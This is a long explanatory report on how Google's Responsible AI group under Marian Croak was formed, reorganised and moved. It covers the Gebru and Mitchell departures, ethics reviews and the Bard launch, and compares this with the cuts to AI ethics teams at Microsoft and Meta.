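# Google's Responsible AI group under Marian Croak and the fate of corporate AI ethics teams

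## How Google's responsible AI group was formed and later moved

Responsible AI is the technology industry's name for work on the ethical and social effects of AI systems, such as bias, opaque decisions and harm to users. Google has had staff for it since at least 2018, when the company published its AI Principles, a set of rules for how it would develop and use AI. In February 2021 Google placed its AI ethics researchers under one executive, the engineer Marian Croak, in a group later named Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology (RAI-HCT). In April 2024 the company announced that it would move the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, which builds its Gemini models. People disagree about whether Croak's group strengthened or weakened Google's ethics research. They also disagree about whether competition in generative AI (systems that produce text, images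 and code) explains why Google, Microsoft and Meta all broke up such teams.

### The departures of Gebru and Mitchell

The consolidation followed a public dispute over the Ethical AI team, a Google research group led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru was known for showing that facial recognition systems identify White people more accurately than Black people. She left Google in early December 2020 after a conflict over a research paper critical of the company's technology. Executives had demanded that she retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru said Google had fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, by Bloomberg reporters Grant and Bass (2021), gives both accounts but calls her exit a dismissal.

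Google maintained its account of the departure in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*, writing that "a prominent researcher left." It said it had since revised its research review process for consistency and transparency, appointed human resources specialists to review certain sensitive exits, and more than doubled its employee retention team. The change to research review matters most here because the dispute began when management objected to a paper.

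Members of Gebru's team defended her and criticised Google on Twitter. Two weeks after she left, a group of Google's AI researchers sent management a list of demands for new policies and new leadership. Google locked Mitchell out of its corporate network in mid-January 2021 and dismissed her in February. She was locked out but still an employee when Google announced Croak's appointment. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter item *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* describes Google as restructuring after it had dismissed both women, which is the wrong order for Mitchell.

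### What Google gave Croak to run

The announcement came on 18 February 2021. Croak was a vice president of engineering with more than 200 patents, many of them in the technology that carries phone calls over the internet. In six years at Google, she had worked on keeping its services running and on bringing public Wi-Fi to India's railways. Her background was not in AI ethics research, although her doctoral dissertation dealt with the social factors behind bias between groups. She had already moderated a meeting about the dispute, a few days after Gebru's exit, with researchers and the Black Googlers Network on one side and Jeff Dean, the senior vice president in charge of Google AI, and Megan Kacholia, the manager who had dismissed Gebru, on the other.

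According to Google's own account, *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google* (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021), Croak had created a new "center of expertise" within Google Research and would lead it. A person familiar with the change told Grant and Bass that the center included the Ethical AI team, fairness staff who worked on machine learning, computer vision and language processing, and the engineers who built fairness products. Kacholia, the manager whom members of the Ethical AI team had criticised most directly, no longer oversaw these researchers. Croak reported to Dean, the senior vice president above Kacholia, who kept his position.

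Croak told Hejazi Moghadam that she wanted researchers and applied engineers to design frameworks, software and best practices together, so that Google could show its systems behaved responsibly. She supported both pure and applied research and said the results needed to reach the outside world. Most institutions had written their principles only in the previous five years, she said, and people were still fighting over what the words meant: "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" She hoped the field could have that conversation "in a more diplomatic way". Her model was her earlier work on internet telephony, where she had brought together fast-moving internet engineers and more methodical colleagues, though the two groups clashed badly at first.

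Some of the people Croak was about to manage had publicly attacked Google only weeks before, so her call for diplomacy was probably about more than academic definitions. The published interview does not cover the power to approve or stop a product launch. If anyone at Google did that work, it was another team.

### RAI-HCT and RESIN

Jen Gennai founded the other team, Responsible Innovation, in 2018. The press usually calls it RESIN. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, it grew out of controversies such as the employee protests against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. Gennai had helped write the AI Principles, and her team's job was to apply them to projects.

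RAI-HCT was a research group whose mission, according to Google Research's *Responsible AI* page, was to develop methods, technologies and best practices for building AI responsibly. Its subjects included fairness, the documentation of training data, ways of explaining a model's predictions, and adversarial testing, in which researchers feed a model hostile inputs to find its weaknesses. It produced papers, datasets and tools. One paper on that page adapts the datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was created, for health records. Another presents resources for measuring stereotypes about region and religion in India, because most work on bias in language models had dealt with Western societies.

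In an undated interview with HubSpot, given soon after Google announced Croak's group, Gennai said that her own team, RESIN, handled policy, operations and governance, while Croak's added technical and research expertise. RESIN's staff included social scientists, human rights specialists, lawyers and former diplomats, some of them part-time. Gennai said she avoided calling it an "ethics" team because people differ about what is ethical and the label might imply that colleagues were behaving badly.

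A RESIN review was an ethics review that checked for possible harm before release. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* describes the steps. A team building a model, dataset or product feature could first bring questions to experts at office hours or ask for fairness testing. Before launch, it could request an AI Principles review. The reviewers then rated the risk by how much the system's failure would harm people and society, and compared the case with earlier ones.

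Such a review could hold a product back. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes how this happened with Parti and Imagen, two models that generate images from text. Reviewers saw that unrestricted generation of human figures would allow deepfakes, violent or pornographic pictures and harmful stereotypes, so Google blocked all images of people, even in internal tests. Employees complained, partly because rival models had no such block. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and found that an existing classifier could pick out the photorealistic ones, so Google relaxed the rule to allow people without photorealistic faces. It still did not release Imagen to the public. Internal checks had found that the model favoured lighter skin tones and, in pictures of professions, Western gender stereotypes. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports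 that the company later weighed the risk of deepfakes against the benefit of photorealistic images to small businesses, and agreed to make the technology available with filters and strict testing.

It is less clear how binding these reviews were. Digital Watch reports that most teams had no duty to consult RESIN, which fits Google's wording that a team "can request" a review. Yet Google wrote in the 2023 update that it reviewed all generative AI projects. The two statements imply different degrees of power, though both can be true if Google tightened its practice only for generative AI. The review counts are also hard to reconcile. Google said it had more than doubled its reviews in 2023, to over 500, which implies fewer than about 300 in 2022. Elsewhere it cited "thousands" of reviews since 2019. Either the earlier years were much busier or Google was counting something else.

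The two groups also sat in different parts of the company. Croak's was in Google Research. RESIN moved in 2022 to the Office of Compliance and Integrity, which BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* places in the global affairs division. A conference biography, Machine Learning Week's *Jen Gennai*, gives her title as Head of Responsible Innovation, Global Affairs. The groups' similar names cause confusion. Digital Watch, writing about RESIN, ends by calling it "the Responsible AI team", which a reader could easily take for Croak's. A change to RESIN is evidence about how Google checked its projects but not, on its own, about ethics research.

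### The moves of 2023 and 2024

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain, its main AI research team, with DeepMind, but left Responsible AI out of the merger. Fortune (2023) reported that the unit under the executive James Manyika would continue to work on responsible AI, quantum computing, health and climate. Most of the people training Google's largest models now worked in a different division from RAI-HCT.

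RESIN, Gennai's team of about 30, was the first to be broken up. In January 2024 she left abruptly, and Google moved around 90% of the team to Trust and Safety, the department that fights abuse of Google's services. The other 10%, roughly three people, stayed. Sara Tangdall, the team's lead specialist on the ethics of the AI Principles, left the same month for Salesforce. BTW Media found no reports of layoffs. Employees doubted that Google could still keep its promise to develop AI responsibly, and they did not know who would now run the reviews, which had covered the Bard chatbot and other products the year before. Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel replied that the change brought responsible AI work into an established Trust and Safety programme and would strengthen and extend that work. He declined to say how the company would handle RESIN's work in future.

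Both sides had a case. Google had said in its 2023 update that it was spreading its AI Principles operations across several functions and folding AI reviews into its general system for managing business risk, so the split roughly followed a plan. Google also had hundreds of other people working on AI oversight. But RESIN had the widest remit of any of these teams, covering all of Google's core services, and a spokesperson could not say who would do the reviews, which was what employees were asking. Digital Watch places Trust and Safety in global affairs too, so most of RESIN only changed departments within one division and moved no closer to the people building models.

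Google announced RAI-HCT's move in April 2024 in *Building for our AI future*, a note to employees from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The note described a large reorganisation meant to simplify decisions and speed up work. All teams building models would move to Google DeepMind. The responsible AI teams in Research would join them "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, where Google was putting more money into testing. Pichai argued that the changes made it clearer who was accountable at each stage and strengthened the links between models, products and users.

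Working beside the model builders would seem to give responsible AI researchers more influence, because they can raise a problem while there is still time to fix it. But speed was also a stated aim of the reorganisation, and a team that finds faults can slow a launch. Pichai did not explain how Google would settle conflicts between speed and fixing faults. He also narrowed Google Research's mandate to computing systems, the foundations of machine learning, and "applied science and society". Responsible AI had been on the division's list of subjects a year before. The 2024 list did not name it, although "applied science and society" could cover some of it.

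### The 2026 transfer to global affairs

In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced changes at Google DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Later that month, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported, from an internal email, that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility unit of about 90 people into global affairs. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the transfer to early September and notes that it brings the unit closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work.

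The fullest retelling of Woo's story is Drecksler's (2026) *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*, a short item in an e-commerce newsletter. The unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and it studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* lists similar worries about access, independence and the ability to detect threats. Google answered that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

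That defence is hard to reconcile with the one from 2024, when Pichai moved researchers into DeepMind to be near the models. In 2026 Google moved a responsibility unit out of DeepMind to be near other responsibility teams. Each arrangement has merits, but Google cannot have based both on keeping teams near the models.

It remains unclear whether any former RAI-HCT staff were among the 90, because Drecksler describes the unit's tasks but not where its members came from. Weapons risk and the psychology of chatbot use differ somewhat from the fairness and data documentation that made up much of RAI-HCT's published work, though the two groups could still share people. The 2026 transfer is good evidence of how Google now treats a responsibility team, but weak evidence of what happened to Croak's researchers.

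### Whether Google dissolved the group

Google announced a transfer in 2024, and the record doesn't support saying that the group was dissolved. Pichai's announcement named neither Croak nor RAI-HCT. The group's name was still in use on 27 August 2026, when TIME's *Marian Croak* (2026), a profile in the magazine's list of influential people in AI, gave her title as vice president for Responsible AI and Human Centered Technology at Google. Croak told the magazine she wanted people to compare models by user sentiment, cultural intelligence and lasting value as well as by technical benchmarks, and the profile adds that research on such measures already feeds into Google's models. TIME discloses a technology partnership with Google, which is a reason for caution about the profile's praise but hardly about her job title.

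At the start of August 2026, Google Research also still had a web page presenting RAI-HCT as a working team. The page is weak evidence that the team was still active, because Google may not have updated it. None of the dated papers it features is later than 2022, and it still features one co-written by Gebru and Mitchell, five years after both had left Google. The safest description is that Google moved the responsible AI teams in Research, that Croak kept her title, and that the present size and make-up of her group are unknown. It is fair to say, though, that Google broke up RESIN.

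### What "stronger" could mean

Whether these changes made Google's ethics research stronger depends on which of at least four meanings of "stronger" is used. One is having more staff. Croak's group began with several teams, whereas the Ethical AI team had been only one, but putting existing employees under a new manager does not add anyone. Google also promised in 2021 to double its AI ethics staff, but the promise alone does not show that it did.

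A second sense is more freedom to publish, the central issue in Gebru's dispute. This depends on whether researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company, not on how many papers they produced. A third sense is better research, which is separate from freedom to publish. A group might publish freely but have little of interest to report, or do excellent work on questions that don't trouble management.

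The last is more influence on products, which Google has cited to defend its reorganisations since 2024. This can conflict with freedom to publish, because a researcher who works with the Gemini team may get a fault fixed before launch but be unable to write about it if the details are commercially sensitive. Influence on products is also the hardest of the four to observe from outside. The Imagen case is public only because Google chose to describe it, and a company has little reason to describe cases where it overruled its own ethics staff.

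## What people inside Google said about the group

Google's own staff were better placed than outsiders to judge how much influence the ethics researchers had and how freely they could publish. The technology newsletter Emerging Tech Brew interviewed named current and former employees at length for *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (June 2022). Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (April 2023) also drew on long interviews, mostly with anonymous employees, current and former. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the Tech Brew interviews show what people thought of Croak's group before Google felt pressure from it.

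### Named staff on the new organisation

Tulsee Doshi, head of product for RAI-HCT, told Tech Brew that the consolidation had given responsible AI work more structure and made it more visible to senior management. She said that having one set of leaders made it easier for the teams to agree on goals and talk to one another. As an example, she cited model cards and data cards, which the group was building tools to produce more automatically across the company. These short documents record how a model performed in tests or where a dataset came from.

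Google's own publications give her some support. In mid-2022 Google reported that the number of AI Principles reviews leading to a model or data card had risen 68% in a year. *Lift as you lead* (Jana 2022) describes one such case. Google Translate researchers had built a dataset for studying gender bias. RESIN's reviewers, including Jana, recommended a data card, and a designer on Croak's team helped make it. In June 2022 RAI-HCT also gave product teams a long questionnaire that scored how well their models followed responsible AI practice and identified what to improve. But a data card can document a problem without fixing it, and Google did not report how many teams had changed a product because of the questionnaire.

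Alex Hanna, a senior research scientist, and Dylan Baker, a software engineer, saw much less progress. Both had left the Ethical AI team in February 2022 for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. Hanna said the remit of responsible AI had not expanded. Baker said product teams had little incentive to change anything for ethical reasons, and described a push to keep the research as just research. Baker thought more money for the team would not change the balance of power, because Google could still fire everyone "tomorrow".

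Blake Lemoine, a senior software engineer in the division, gave a mixed account in the same week that he said Google had put him on paid leave. He thought the company was "heading in the right direction", and said that YouTube and Safe Search, whose teams hear from customers when something goes wrong, actively asked for ethics reviews. But he regarded them as exceptions. No product organisation had to get a review from his division, so the researchers had to persuade each one that ethics would improve its product. If they failed, he said, "it's not like they stop making the product."

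Doshi and Lemoine could both be right. Better communication might bring more product teams to the researchers without obliging any of them to take the advice. Croak described a success in May 2021. Her team had helped find that an algorithm for detecting abnormal heart rhythms through a phone made more errors on darker skin, a problem Google had to address before release. RAI-HCT evidently had some influence when a product team cooperated, but nobody Tech Brew interviewed claimed it could stop a team that refused.

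### Whether the staff doubled

At a Wall Street Journal event on 11 May 2021, Croak promised to double the staff but set no deadline. According to Kanebridge News' *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*, a reprint of the Journal's report, new hires would bring the team she led to 200 researchers in the coming years. Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021) reported that Google would not give details of the funding. A year later, the company still would not give Tech Brew a timeline or a headcount, and Croak said only that the teams were growing. Hanna said of the doubling, "That definitely hasn't happened."

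The most useful public figure comes from Jana, who wrote in March 2022 that Croak's and Gennai's teams together had more than 200 people. Croak had promised to double only her own team to 200, so we have to subtract Gennai's team, RESIN. If RESIN already had about 30 people, as it did in 2024, and the total was only a little above 200, Croak had around 170. That would be short of her target but well above the starting size of about 100 that her promise implied. This estimate is shaky because "more than 200" has no upper limit, and because Google expanded RESIN during 2022, so its size that March is a guess.

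Even an exact headcount would not separate new hires from transferred staff. Google's accounts of which teams went into the group also vary widely. Doshi counted five or six original teams, a company representative in May 2021 counted ten, and Google's progress update for that year referred to "dozens". At least one team, which worked on accessibility, had since moved out.

Google also changed whom it counted. Croak had promised 200 "researchers", and by the end of 2021 Google was describing a team "growing to 200 experts". In mid-2022 its figure of "more than 200" covered everyone across the company who worked full-time on putting responsible AI into practice. By then Google had not shown that it had kept Croak's promise, but she had never set a deadline, so it had not clearly broken it either. Hanna was probably right that the group had not doubled by the time she left, but the figures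 don't support a claim that it had not grown at all.

### Getting papers approved

The dispute over Gebru's paper had made publication approval the most pressing issue for the Ethical AI team. Ghaffary (2021) reported for Recode in June that the team's ten members wanted Google to commit publicly to academic freedom and to clarify how it reviewed research. Google had agreed to only one of their demands, a restructuring, and the team learned of it from a news article. One researcher said Croak had invited them to help draft a charter and then "disappeared for a month or two" before presenting the finished organisation. Croak told the team there had been a miscommunication.

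Hanna told Tech Brew a year later that the problem had never been resolved. Croak encouraged the team to continue its research, but approval was still "arduous", and a paper's reception depended heavily on its reviewer. Google declined to tell Tech Brew whether it had changed the process, although its 2021 update had already reported a revision. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* reported that a February 2021 memo from Jeff Dean gave lawyers a permanent role in sensitive research.

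A dispute involving El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time Google researcher and university professor, suggests that the trouble went beyond the Ethical AI team. He had used mathematical arguments to warn that the largest AI models carry unusual security and privacy risks. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, published in The New York Times, reports that Google refused in January 2022 to let him publish a paper critical of large models. Its reviewers asked for substantial changes, and he released the paper through École Polytechnique instead. Bloomberg dates the paper to late 2022 and reports that Google questioned his taking part under its name and that he volunteered to drop the affiliation. Both reports say the paper came out without Google's name on it, but they differ on how far Google forced that outcome. Neither places him in Croak's group.

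Hanna left nine months before ChatGPT appeared, so Google's race to match it cannot explain the approval process she described in her complaint.

### The "code red" and the ethics staff

Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former workers and read internal documents. By their account, the company's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022 and became willing to take more risk, reasoning that the public might forgive a flawed product if Google called it an experiment. Pichai reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to AI products, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that month. A current employee told Fortune in February 2023 that project timelines had become shorter.

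The workers told Bloomberg that the ethics group Google had promised to expand was now disempowered and demoralised. Managers had told the staff responsible for safety and ethics not to obstruct or try to kill any of the generative AI tools. Two employees said ethics reviews of products were still almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were Google Cloud, which reviewed its own products and customer deals, and research on sensitive subjects such as biometrics or children, which had to go to RESIN. Research papers also needed approval.

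Bloomberg also reported that the responsible AI team had lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programmes, in the January 2023 layoffs, which affected about 12,000 workers across Google and its parent company. Three is a small number if the team had around 200 members, although losing a senior manager could do disproportionate damage. The article does not make clear whether the three worked for Croak.

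Google denied that it had downgraded the work. Its spokesperson Brian Gabriel said responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that applied its AI Principles. Some employees thought that the safety checks on the new products were sufficient and that Bard, Google's chatbot, was safer than its competitors. Others wanted to release new technology quickly so that public feedback could improve it. One former employee said that before the code red, engineers had found it hard even to get access to Google's most advanced models. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, saw "some positive changes" coming from the competition with OpenAI, though he had worked on Google's chatbots only until 2020.

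Nemade and the critics could both be right, since moving faster might well have made Google better for its users and still have given its ethics staff less say. The employees who thought the checks were sufficient disagreed with the critics more directly. The launch of Bard is the best-documented test of which side was right.

### The decision to launch Bard

At launch, Google's chatbot Bard ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, an earlier Google language model (Google, 2023). Google reported in its 2022 update that the Advanced Technology Review Council, a committee of senior executives that handles the hardest cases, ruled in 2021 that no large language model should launch without a full AI Principles review. It also reported that LaMDA had eleven such reviews and that the council decided in 2022 to put testing and guardrails ahead of a quick release.

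Google approached Bard differently from the start. In December 2022 Gennai called RESIN together and suggested that faster releases might require some compromises. Google scored its products for readiness in several categories. Child safety still had to reach 100%, but on fairness, she said, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". Bloomberg does not explain how Google calculated the scores, so the size of the concession is hard to judge.

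Senior executives were under pressure too. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the review council that Pichai was pushing hard for releases and that the council should fast-track AI projects. The New York Times heard a recording in which Gennai told her staff that Walker had asked for the executives' concerns at the meeting and added, "Let's get in line." Some executives said they would maintain safety standards.

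In February 2023 an employee wrote in an internal message group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note. Staff who tested the chatbot before its release reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death.

In March two RESIN reviewers submitted a risk evaluation and recommended that Google block the release of Bard. People who spoke to the Times said Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, calling it an experiment.

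Gennai disputed this account. She told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She had passed the expanded analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with extra guardrails and disclaimers.

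Her second answer fits Google's published procedure, which left the final decision on applications affecting several products to the review council. Her first is harder to reconcile with it, because Google had written in 2022 that a review could end in approval, conditional approval or non-approval, and mentioned no exception for experiments. Gennai did not deny removing the recommendation in either reply, as published. The two versions of the document would show whether she also understated the risks, but neither news report reproduces them.

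A former employee later repeated the story anonymously in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, adding that nothing forced product teams to work with the fairness team. Lemoine had said much the same. Google dismissed these as "old claims" from one person and said they misrepresented how it launches products. The source may also have spoken to the Times or Bloomberg, so the article is weak independent confirmation.

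These accounts concern RESIN and the executives above it, and none describes Croak or her researchers taking part in the decision. The launch is good evidence that Google would override its own reviewers when it was in a hurry.

### Who spoke, and what they could compare

Most of the named critics had worked at Google. Hanna and Baker had joined Gebru's institute, as had Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher who told Bloomberg it had been "a scary time" to work on AI ethics at the company. Bloomberg also quotes Mitchell, whom Google had fired. Their grievances might colour their accounts, but Hanna and Baker had criticised Google on the record in 2021, when they still worked there and had more to lose. Doshi had the opposite bias, because she helped to run the organisation she was praising.

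A larger problem is that the published interviews probably make the group look unhappier than it was, because contented staff have little reason to talk to a reporter. Most of the named criticism came from the Ethical AI team, which had ten people in a group of perhaps 100. According to Bloomberg's 2021 article, some other responsible AI researchers were more hopeful about their prospects at Google but declined to be quoted.

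Anonymity let current employees speak without risking their jobs, but it also means readers cannot tell how many of Bloomberg's 18 sources worked for Croak, for Gennai or for neither. The Times had 15 sources across Google and Microsoft, some of whom may also have spoken to Bloomberg. The recording of Gennai and the screenshots of employees' messages are stronger evidence because they do not depend on anyone's memory or motives.

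There is also no proper baseline, because nobody asked the same staff the same questions before February 2021. Bloomberg's reporting that April suggests that the earlier years were difficult too. Google had taken some of the Ethical AI team's advice and resisted much of the rest. Mitchell said she had to bring in people two levels above her to be taken seriously. In 2020, legal discussions went on for months over a plan to study whether the self-driving system of Waymo, Google's sister company, detected pedestrians of all skin tones equally well. The 2022 complaints of weak influence and obstructed research therefore show that the consolidation had not fixed these problems, but they can't show that it made them worse.

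The change after ChatGPT is clearer in Google's product launches. Google judged Meena, a chatbot it announced in 2020, too risky to release, and it held LaMDA back in 2022. In March 2023, it launched Bard against its reviewers' advice. Reviewing launches was RESIN's job, and the interviews contain no comparable sequence of events for Croak's researchers.

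## How Microsoft's and Meta's cuts compare, and whether the AI race explains them

On 6 March 2023, two weeks before Google opened Bard to the public, Microsoft told the last members of its ethics and society team that it was eliminating the team. Meta had ended a similar team in September 2022 and split up another in November 2023. The companies made these three decisions at different times and for partly different reasons, although the cuts look like a single trend.

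### Microsoft's ethics and society team

The fullest account of Microsoft's cut is Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which draws on interviews with current and former employees and a recording of a meeting. The ethics and society team belonged to Microsoft's AI organisation and had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It helped product designers apply the company's rules, which a separate body, the Office of Responsible AI, wrote. A former employee said people would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them, so the team showed them how and had to "create rules in areas where there were none." One of its tools was Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harm a product might do.

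In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and transferred most of the others elsewhere in the company. In a recorded meeting, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI, attributed the change to "very very high" pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to take OpenAI's latest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed." When an employee asked him to reconsider, citing the harm Microsoft's products could do to society, he declined because "the pressures remain the same." He said that the team was not going away, but that more of its work would happen inside the product teams and the central hub would hand over some of its responsibilities. The remaining members found they were too few to carry out their plans, and about five months later Microsoft told them in an online meeting that it was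 eliminating the team.

Much of the team's late work dealt with the risks of OpenAI's technology. In 2022 it wrote a memo on Bing Image Creator, which generated pictures with OpenAI's DALL-E system. In tests, prompts containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, had produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. The researchers warned that complaints from artists could damage Microsoft's brand, and suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for the name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in several countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. Both statements could be true, but Platformer does not describe the changes, so it is hard to judge how much the memo achieved.

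Microsoft also replied that the Office of Responsible AI remained and that its overall investment in the work was growing. Natasha Crampton, who ran that office, wrote in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. She said Microsoft had moved former ethics and society staff into user research and design teams, and that closing what was left of their team affected seven people. A year later, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that more than half of the 400 people were full-time. Full-time staff had therefore grown from 129 to over 200, although some of the additions were existing employees.

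The advocacy group Center for AI Policy was unimpressed. In *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), it assumed that the 400 did the work of about 300 full-time staff, which it calculated was at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce. That share is small, but the growth still counts against the idea that Microsoft was abandoning responsible AI. The company had lost something narrower, a dedicated team for turning its principles into product design.

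### Meta's two teams

Meta dismantled two teams with similar names within 14 months, Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI. The Responsible Innovation team looked for possible harm to society in all of Meta's products, including Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, set it up in 2018. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded the team, which had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists.

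Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, treats the decision to disband Meta's Responsible Innovation team as part of a cost-cutting drive. Meta had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, its shares had lost more than half their value that year, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said teams would shrink. A Meta spokesperson gave a different reason, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta Dissolves its "Responsible Innovation Team"* (2022), saying the company could make better use of the resources in teams devoted to specific issues. APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*, a repost of a CNET story, adds that most members were to continue similar work elsewhere in the company, though Meta did not guarantee them jobs.

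The Responsible AI team worked only on AI systems. It started in 2020 with 30 people, grew to nearly 40 and had fallen to about 25 by late 2023. These figures are approximate because they come from *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, a summary that Benzinga produced partly with AI tools from an Insider report. The team had published more than 20 "system cards", which explain how Facebook and Instagram recommend content, but it had also turned towards legal compliance. One insider described its new purpose as "we make sure we don't break any laws or get sued again." Jerome Pesenti, who had led Meta's AI organisation, thought the change reasonable but acknowledged that not everyone did.

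Pesenti's own organisation had disappeared by then. In June 2022, Meta announced that it would give its product groups ownership of the AI systems they used, because a central organisation had found it hard to integrate closely with those groups (Meta, 2022). The Responsible AI team moved to a group called Social Impact. In November 2023, Meta split the team, moving most members to the generative AI product group and the rest to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict, citing The Information. Meta said the members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. It had laid off some of the team earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*.

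Smaller platforms made similar cuts. Twitter eliminated its ethics unit in late 2022, according to TechTarget's *Reasons for and effects of Microsoft cutting AI ethics unit*. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, had cut its ethical AI team.

The table compares Microsoft's and Meta's decisions with Google's two moves of 2024.

| Team | Date | Size | Where staff went | Company's reason | Criticism |
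|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society | October 2022 and March 2023 | About 30 in 2020, about 7 after October 2022, then none | Most to other Microsoft teams; the last seven lost their posts | A more effective structure, with more staff in product teams | An employee said it exposed the business and the public to risk |
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | September 2022 | About two dozen | Most to other roles at Meta, with no guarantee of a job | Better use of resources in issue-specific teams | Press coverage linked it to cost-cutting |
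| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | About 25 shortly before | Most to the generative AI product group, others to AI infrastructure | To "better scale to meet our future needs" | An insider said the team had already turned to compliance |
| Google, RESIN | January 2024 | About 30 | About 90% to Trust and Safety | To strengthen and extend the work | Employees did not know who would run the reviews |
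| Google, responsible AI teams in Research | April 2024 | Not published | Google DeepMind | To be closer to where Google builds its models | In 2026 staff objected when Google moved a DeepMind responsibility unit away from the Gemini teams |

### Competition, cost-cutting or a preference for embedding

Competition in generative AI cannot easily explain Meta's first cut. Meta ended the Responsible Innovation team more than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and five months before Meta formed its own generative AI product group. Its falling revenue and share price are a better explanation, though not a complete one, because Meta dissolved the whole team while planning to keep most of its members. Much larger layoffs followed. According to *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023), Meta cut 13% of its workforce in 2022 and announced 10,000 more job losses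 in March 2023. Ethics staff could lose their jobs in cuts of that size without anyone singling them out.

The evidence that competition explains the cuts is much stronger at Microsoft. Speaking privately to the people affected, Montgomery gave speed as the reason for moving them. A manager might blame pressure from above just to end an argument, but Microsoft had a large commercial incentive to hurry. It later told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Cost-cutting explains at most the last step, when Microsoft included the team's final seven people in a round of 10,000 layoffs. It had already broken up most of the team in October by transferring people, which saves little money.

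That October reorganisation also came before ChatGPT, but Microsoft was already putting OpenAI's models into products, so for Microsoft the race had begun before the public knew much about it. The release of ChatGPT is therefore a poor marker of when the race began for Microsoft, though it is a useful one for Meta, which had no generative AI product group at the time.

Meta's split of the Responsible AI team is harder to explain. The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* connects it with Meta's heavy spending to compete with OpenAI and Google, and Verdict describes a plan to shift resources to generative AI. Competition is a plausible motive, but there is no equivalent of the Montgomery recording to support it. In interviews with TechTarget, Nikhil Lai of Forrester pointed instead to Zuckerberg's "year of efficiency", and Michael Bennett of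 Northeastern University suggested that Meta expected new AI laws and would soon need legal compliance more than advice from its own ethicists. Bennett was speculating, but his suggestion fits the insider's description of a team already preoccupied with lawsuits.

The best evidence on whether the AI race explains Google's changes is Pichai's April 2024 note, in which he wrote that the changes it announced continued a year of work to "improve velocity and execution". But he said he was moving the responsible AI teams to bring them closer to the models. He also wrote that Google was standardising launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, both of which would add checks. Cost-cutting explains little, since both of Google's 2024 moves were mainly transfers.

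The companies may also have sincerely believed in embedding, or placing ethics staff inside the teams that build models or products, because they did the same with other AI specialists. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter item *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* noted that Microsoft had brought AI research closer to its cloud business in 2018 and moved its data and AI units into a business applications group in 2021. Meta's June 2022 reorganisation also covered the people who worked on recommendations, advertising and augmented reality.

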